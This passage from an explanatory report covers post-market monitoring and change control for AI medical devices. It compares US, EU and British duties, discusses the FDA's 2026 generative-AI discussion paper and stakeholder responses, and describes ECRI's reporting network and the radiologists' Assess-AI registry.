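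Hospitals may find it hard to learn what a plan permits. The review of radiology devices found that most plans covered retraining, compatibility with more equipment and algorithm improvements, but that the public summaries did not mention continuous performance monitoring or the amount of drift that would trigger retraining. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 74% of the plans examined by Dabek and colleagues gave a public description of how the maker would notify users. Of these, 70% relied on changes to the labelling or instructions, and only 30% mentioned writing to users directly. A radiology department could therefore receive a new version without knowing it unless someone reread the labelling or instructions.

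The European Union has no exact equivalent. Under the AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment unless the maker described the change in its original documentation. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed this description must be, and that its concept of substantial modification does not match anything in the EU's medical device rules.

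### Advice on continuous learning

Hadjiiski and colleagues are cautious about tools that learn continuously. They accept that such a tool could in theory keep improving, but say it is not generally clear when it would improve or even remain stable. They leave open how often a tool should adapt, how to monitor it afterwards, and when and how to intervene if its performance seems to decline.

They recommend that the maker or the hospital's development team check the quality of the new data, including patients' outcomes, and assess the tool's performance after each update. They also want extensive work on practical monitoring methods before these tools enter clinics.

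The advice to assess a tool after every change is almost impossible to follow if the tool adjusts itself after every patient. A clinic with 10,000 patients a month would need 10,000 assessments a month. The obvious solution is to let the tool collect new cases, retrain a copy on them every few months and test the copy before release. The tool patients encounter would then be locked between updates rather than learning continuously, which is probably the safest form of adaptation for now.

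Local retraining also needs care, because the hospital takes over part of the maker's job. *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* warns that retraining a tool locally, or adapting it outside an authorised plan, may change who is liable for harm and require new validation. A hospital that only changes a threshold should still test the new setting on local cases that it did not use to choose that setting.

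### When a supplier changes the language model

None of these checks will happen if nobody knows the software has changed. The maker of a product built on a language model can reduce this risk by pinning the version, which means keeping the same version of the model until the maker chooses to switch. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* links pinning to retesting the product whenever the model changes. It also notes that suppliers of closed models often do not reveal how they train and update them. A maker can hardly write a change plan for decisions its supplier has not disclosed. If the supplier withdraws the pinned version, the maker has to move to a new one.

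American quality rules may not be enough to oversee generative AI. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the rules require makers to retest a product after a design change, but generative AI may change continuously or drift without any distinct modification.

Running the same test on a product every night can reveal an unannounced change to its underlying model, as Innolitics proposed to the FDA in 2024. The product's maker could use 200 written cases with agreed answers. A language model may answer the same question differently on different days, so staff would first have to measure how many answers normally change. If about six usually differ from the night before and one night 40 do, the supplier has probably altered the model. Clinicians could then read those 40 answers to judge whether the product had become less safe, and suspend it if necessary.

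The test can reveal changes only in the kinds of cases it contains. A new model might handle all 200 cases as well as the old one and still give worse advice about a rare drug interaction, so clinicians also need to review a sample of the product's real answers.

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI raises the problem of suppliers changing their models, and suggests a confidential file in which a supplier could commit to giving notice of updates. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the maker of a product built on the model would remain responsible for showing that the product was safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). Because taking part would be voluntary for suppliers, a hospital buying such a product should ask its maker which version of the model it uses, how much warning the maker gets before that version changes, and who tests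 the replacement.

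## Post-market monitoring and who must carry it out

Post-market monitoring is the collection and review of evidence on a device's safety and performance after it goes on sale. American, European and British law all give most of this work to the manufacturer, although the hospital usually holds the records needed to check whether a result was right. Many of the duties begin only when somebody notices harm. An American manufacturer must report a death linked to its device if it hears of one, but it seldom has to measure how often the device misses disease.

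### Duties in the United States

A medical device maker must investigate complaints. If it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, it must report this to the FDA, usually within 30 days. It must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again.

Hospitals have a narrower duty. They must report deaths to the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker, within ten working days, but they don't have to report malfunctions. The rules exempt physicians' offices, and individual clinicians report only if they choose to. A family practice that uses an autonomous tool such as LumineticsCore, which is meant for primary care, may therefore have no federal duty to report a missed case, even if the patient loses their sight.

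The FDA can demand more for a particular product by ordering a surveillance study or attaching conditions to an authorisation, but for most AI devices it only makes recommendations. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* describes the agency's suggestion that makers' quality systems include a plan for monitoring performance. When the FDA asked for advice on real-world monitoring in 2025, it noted that tests on past cases give a baseline but are not designed to predict performance in changing conditions (Law, 2025).

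### The European Union's two sets of rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires more active monitoring. Every manufacturer must write a monitoring plan and run a monitoring system proportionate to the device's risk. Manufacturers must update their safety reports at least every two years for Class IIa devices and every year for Class IIb and III devices. All manufacturers must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 10 if a patient died or unexpectedly became much worse. They must also report a statistically significant rise in certain less serious incidents, which requires them to count incidents as well as judge each one.

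The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes any AI medical device that an outside body must assess before sale. This category covers nearly all diagnostic software. Three of the Act's articles are most relevant here.

Article 14 requires the maker to design the tool so that people can understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under the article, these people should also be aware of automation bias. It requires human confirmation of each result only for systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. An autonomous reader therefore seems compatible with Article 14, provided that someone can monitor it and intervene.

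Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the tool, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to monitor the tool according to the maker's instructions, and to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the organisation has reason to think the tool presents a risk, it must inform the maker and the authorities and suspend use.

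Article 72 requires the maker to collect and analyse data on the tool's performance throughout its life. The data may come from hospitals or other sources. A device maker can do this within the monitoring system it already runs under the device rules.

In the prostate MRI case study mentioned earlier, *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, users send doubtful results to a radiologist and record why. Article 14 requires that the user be able to set the result aside. Article 26 requires the hospital to choose and train that user and to tell the maker about problems. Article 72 and the device rules both then require the maker to look for patterns in such records across its customers.

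This arrangement depends on the user doubting the software's output. If the software classifies a scan as normal and everyone accepts the result, the maker has no record to analyse. Article 72 could cover such cases because it requires systematic collection of performance data, but it does not set a sample size or specify who must obtain the biopsy results.

Hospitals do not yet have to meet these AI Act duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and is a year after the original deadline. A tool already on sale by then generally comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. The 2028 date may not be final, because in December 2025 the European Commission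 proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most high-risk duties would not apply directly. Until the high-risk rules apply, the device rules are the main source of monitoring duties.

### Britain

Great Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, but since June 2025 its device regulations have required manufacturers to have a monitoring plan and to report serious incidents within 15 days. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. In England, an NHS standard for health software requires hospitals to appoint a clinical safety officer and keep a hazard log. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, expects them to report incidents in which a device put, or could have put, a patient at risk.

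| | Maker | Hospital | Clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Investigates complaints and reports serious harm and dangerous malfunctions | Reports deaths and serious injuries | May report voluntarily |
| EU device rules | Follows a monitoring plan and reports serious incidents and trends | Depends on national law | Depends on national law |
| EU AI Act, from August 2028 | Collects and analyses performance data | Assigns trained overseers, monitors use, keeps logs and suspends a risky tool | Carries out the oversight the hospital assigns |
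| Great Britain | Follows a monitoring plan and reports serious incidents | In the English NHS, appoints a safety officer and logs hazards | Has a professional duty to report |

None of these rules gives a hospital a figure for how many cleared patients it should check.

### Why incident reports miss an autonomous tool's errors

Before a missed cancer leads to an incident report, a doctor has to diagnose the cancer, find out that the patient had an earlier scan, learn that software cleared it, suspect that the software was wrong and take the time to report it. If a radiologist signed the earlier report, the doctor can at least ask that radiologist about it, but an autonomous tool may have left only a log entry at another hospital.

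In the screening clinic from the earlier example, the tool misses 10 of every 100 ill patients, or 120 people a year. Suppose 90 of them are diagnosed within two years, the doctor learns about the software's all-clear in a third of those cases, and one doctor in ten files a report. The regulator then receives three reports. If the tool's sensitivity falls to 80%, it misses 240 people, and the same proportions produce six reports. But even if sensitivity had not changed, there would be six or more reports in about one year in twelve by chance, so the regulator could easily overlook the increase. These proportions are invented, but even with higher ones, most misses would go unreported.

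The definition of a malfunction is also a problem. American rules define it as a failure to meet the device's performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. A tool sold with a sensitivity of 90% is expected to miss one case in ten, so a single miss does not show that it malfunctioned. The miss may still be reportable if it contributed to a serious injury. But regulators most need to hear about a rise in the miss rate, which no one can detect from a single patient's case.

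### What reports, recalls and surveys show

The American record seems broadly consistent with this argument. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic, Cohen and colleagues searched the FDA's incident database for AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023. They found 943 reports, more than 98% of them about fewer than five devices. Hundreds of other devices had hardly any reports. Some of those devices are probably safe and some may have few users, but the database does not show which of them had errors that nobody reported.

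Recalls give a little more information, since a maker usually recalls a product after finding a specific fault. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee and colleagues, 2025) linked 60 of 950 authorised AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and wrong diagnoses or measurements were the most common cause. Early recalls may mean that testing before sale was too limited. They also mean that someone was checking the device for faults, so a hospital cannot assume that a product with no recalls is safer than one with two.

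Few makers have published a plan for monitoring their devices after deployment. A review that Dolin and colleagues cite found such plans for 9% of devices, but it relied on the FDA's public summaries. Makers may have plans that those summaries leave out, so the true share could be much higher. Still, a hospital choosing between two products cannot find out from the public record which maker will monitor its product.

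Hospitals do some testing of their own. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 national survey in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*. Of the hospitals that used predictive models, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data and 44% had evaluated them for bias. Most of these models came with the hospital's records system, and many of those are not authorised devices. The hospitals reported this themselves, and a single test before installation would count as an evaluation, so the share with continuing checks could be much lower.

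A smaller survey about errors, by the patient safety nonprofit ECRI, had 124 respondents, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent reported that an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is too small and probably too self-selected to show how common errors are. The 35% who were unsure may be the most useful figure, because knowing about such errors is part of these respondents' jobs.

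### The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a non-binding discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It covers products such as those built on language models, but not the image classifiers that make up most of today's authorised devices. The agency's web page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. The page also leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

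The paper places each function of a device on two axes. One is how independently the function acts. The least independent functions only give information, such as a risk score for heart disease. At the next level, functions direct someone towards an action. Above that, they act under a clinician's supervision, and the most independent act by themselves. The other axis is how much harm would follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, gives several of the FDA's examples.

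| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gives advice | Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises whether chest pain needs emergency care |
| Acts by itself | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke |

The grid usefully separates autonomy from danger, so Utah's acne creams and blood thinners would fall in different places. The FDA also recognises that the boundary between information and direction is gradual. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not soften a firm instruction, and a chatbot may begin with general facts and end by telling the patient what to do. Patients may be less able than clinicians to judge whether an answer is reliable, which could raise the risk of a function that addresses them directly.

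The grid does not yet specify how much evidence a maker needs. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper does not set out the testing or monitoring for each part of the grid, or explain how the grid relates to the existing risk classes. The law firm also notes that the FDA took years to move from its 2019 discussion paper on AI to its main guidance documents, and that generative AI could follow the same path.

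For monitoring after sale, the FDA lists three options.

| Option | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the benchmark tests used before sale | A change in the software, including one made by the supplier of the language model | A change in patients, equipment or how people use the tool |
| Having clinicians review a sample of real cases | Errors in ordinary use | Rare errors, unless the sample is large or well chosen |
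| Monitoring for drift | A change in inputs, outputs or performance | Harm that leaves the monitored figures unchanged |

The maker of a tool with serious consequences would need more than one of these. Repeated benchmarks, for instance, would not have caught the scanner upgrades in Aberdeen, because the old test images would have given the same results after the upgrades. The FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring, but this raises the problem, described earlier, that two AI systems can share the same blind spot.

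### Could more monitoring justify less certainty before sale?

The paper's most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. The reason, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), is that a device that accepts open-ended questions and changes over time is hard to evaluate fully in advance.

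Innolitics, a consultancy, has argued for this exchange since 2024. It points out that a premarket study tests one version on one group of patients, months before launch, and that a small company has to pay for it before earning anything. Monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted, like the one in Aberdeen. Innolitics has a commercial interest in helping makers bring products to market, but its argument is serious.

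Post-market monitoring finds errors only after patients have been exposed to them. Suppose clinicians review a random 1% of a tool's outputs and recognise every serious error they see. The tool will have made about 300 serious errors before there is a 95% chance that the sample includes even one. If they review 10%, the number is about 28. The tool's error rate doesn't change these figures, only how quickly the errors accumulate. Accepting 28 errors in return for earlier access might be reasonable for a chatbot that suggests skin creams, but not for one that starts stroke treatment.

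The exchange also requires that the monitoring be carried out. Lenz, a device regulation specialist, writes that the FDA has previously suggested that later data could fill gaps in the evidence, but has been reluctant to accept this in practice. She thinks the FDA may need new legal powers to put the monitoring ideas into effect. Without them, it could authorise a device because the maker promised an audit, then struggle to act if the maker delayed it.

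Evidence before sale is already limited. Lunde found that 62% of the published studies of authorised AI devices were observational, with small and homogeneous groups of patients. Reducing that evidence further makes sense only where errors come to light quickly, do limited harm and are easy to reverse. Missed cancers meet none of these conditions, so a tool that clears patients by itself is a poor candidate for reduced evidence before sale.

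### Makers, physicians and hospitals disagree

The discussion paper had drawn more than 500 comments by the time RAPS's *GenAI* was published, and their advice differed widely. The FDA had asked how to divide monitoring among makers, clinicians, hospitals and professional bodies, and each group has an obvious reason to want another group to do it.

Business groups mostly want rules in proportion to risk. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but asks for objective criteria, because two makers might otherwise place similar products differently. It also fears that a small change in position could greatly change the regulatory burden, so companies would design around the boundary instead of the risk. It wants the FDA to take account of any qualified human who reviews the output before it affects the patient's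 care.

Physicians have good reason to be wary of that last request. If a clinician's review lowers a product's risk rating, the maker may need less evidence, and the clinician's attention takes the place of the missing tests. The experiments on automation bias suggest that it would often be a poor substitute. The American Medical Association (AMA) told the federal government in 2025 that it wanted to limit physicians' liability for AI errors, but also that it wanted physicians to be full partners in post-market surveillance. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups made a similar case to the FDA about the August paper, arguing that makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools.

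Hospitals had said much the same a year earlier, in response to the FDA's 2025 questions about monitoring. According to MedTech Dive, hospitals and medical groups agreed that AI devices need monitoring but considered it the manufacturers' responsibility, partly because many hospitals lack the resources. In its letter (AHA (2025)), the American Hospital Association, which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other organisations, asked the FDA to confine any new standards to medical devices and leave out exempt software, the trade magazine 24x7 reports. The association also warned against monitoring that is "overly burdensome and resource-intensive".

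Paragon Health Institute, a health policy think tank, would reduce monitoring instead of reassigning it. It would rely on ordinary device safety rules where extra AI surveillance would bring little benefit, and reserve special checks for unpredictable tools with a medium or high risk of harm. This would save effort, but it could exempt a predictable tool like Mia from those checks, even though Mia went wrong in Aberdeen only because the images changed.

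The hospitals are right that a small clinic cannot be expected to design a statistical audit, and that a maker with hundreds of customers can spread the cost. But the maker depends on hospitals for later diagnoses, and it has an interest in favourable results. A reasonable division of the work would have the maker pay for the monitoring and do most of the analysis, the hospital supply outcome data and local knowledge, and someone independent of both check the findings. Clinicians would report errors they notice but would not be responsible for detecting a change in the error rate.

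### ECRI's reporting network and FDA contract

ECRI already runs one independent channel, the Problem Reporting Network, which has collected reports about medical devices since 1972. Hospitals and clinicians can report problems free and in confidence, and ECRI's clinical and engineering staff investigate and tell them what they found. If the staff identify a safety risk, ECRI sends a hazard report to makers, hospitals and regulators. ECRI has now added a way to report AI errors, including those caught before they reached a patient.

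Near misses are useful because they can expose a fault before it hurts anyone. At the FDA's November 2024 advisory meeting on generative AI, committee members suggested a central database for errors and regular review of chat transcripts, RAPS reported. ECRI's network could collect some of these errors centrally, but it still depends on someone noticing them. It will therefore probably receive more reports of invented sentences in clinical notes than of results wrongly reported as normal.

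The FDA's contract with ECRI, announced in December 2026, provides for a more systematic approach. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that ECRI will recruit American hospitals to a Clinical AI Advisory Group and analyse 12 months of data from devices in use. ECRI will publish dashboards and evaluation reports. It will also test some devices in its laboratory, according to a Taiwanese news report (康, 2026). Combining hospital data with laboratory tests could help show whether poor results come from a weak product or from a hospital using a good product badly.

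Recruitment runs until March 2027. If the 12 months of data begin only then, the first complete set will not exist until spring 2028. Hospitals that volunteer may be the ones that already monitor their tools well, in which case the dashboards would give too favourable a picture of other hospitals. The project also gives ECRI no power to restrict a device.

That power stays mostly with hospitals. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that Marcus Schabacker, ECRI's chief executive, urged them at a conference in November to decide, before installing a tool, who has the authority to intervene. He also questioned how much protection a nominal human review provides, since a hospital can require a clinician to glance at an X-ray without knowing how often such glances catch a serious error.

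### The radiologists' registry and practice parameter

Radiology has gone further than most specialties in sharing data. The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs a registry called Assess-AI. Departments send it the output of their imaging AI, along with details such as the scanner and the patient's age, and the registry compares the output with the radiologist's report on the same scan. Each department can then see how often its tool and its radiologists disagree, and whether other departments using the same product see similar rates of disagreement.

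If disagreement rises in one department but not in its peers, there is good reason to look for a local cause, such as a scanner upgrade. If it rises everywhere after an update, the first place to look is the maker. A single hospital could not make either comparison. The method adds little work for radiologists because they already write the reports.

Like any comparison with radiologists' reports, the registry counts an error as agreement if the radiologist and the software both make it, and it has nothing to compare when a tool reports normal scans without a radiologist. Departments would have to add biopsy results or later diagnoses to fill these gaps.

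The ACR and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) have also produced a practice parameter for imaging AI, which the ACR's council approved at its 2026 annual meeting. ACR practice parameters are advice to the profession, not regulations, and the college says it does not intend them to set a legal standard of care. A hospital would not break the law by ignoring this one, although a lawyer might still cite it after a patient came to harm.

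The college's new accreditation programme may have more practical effect, because assessors can ask a department for its monitoring records.
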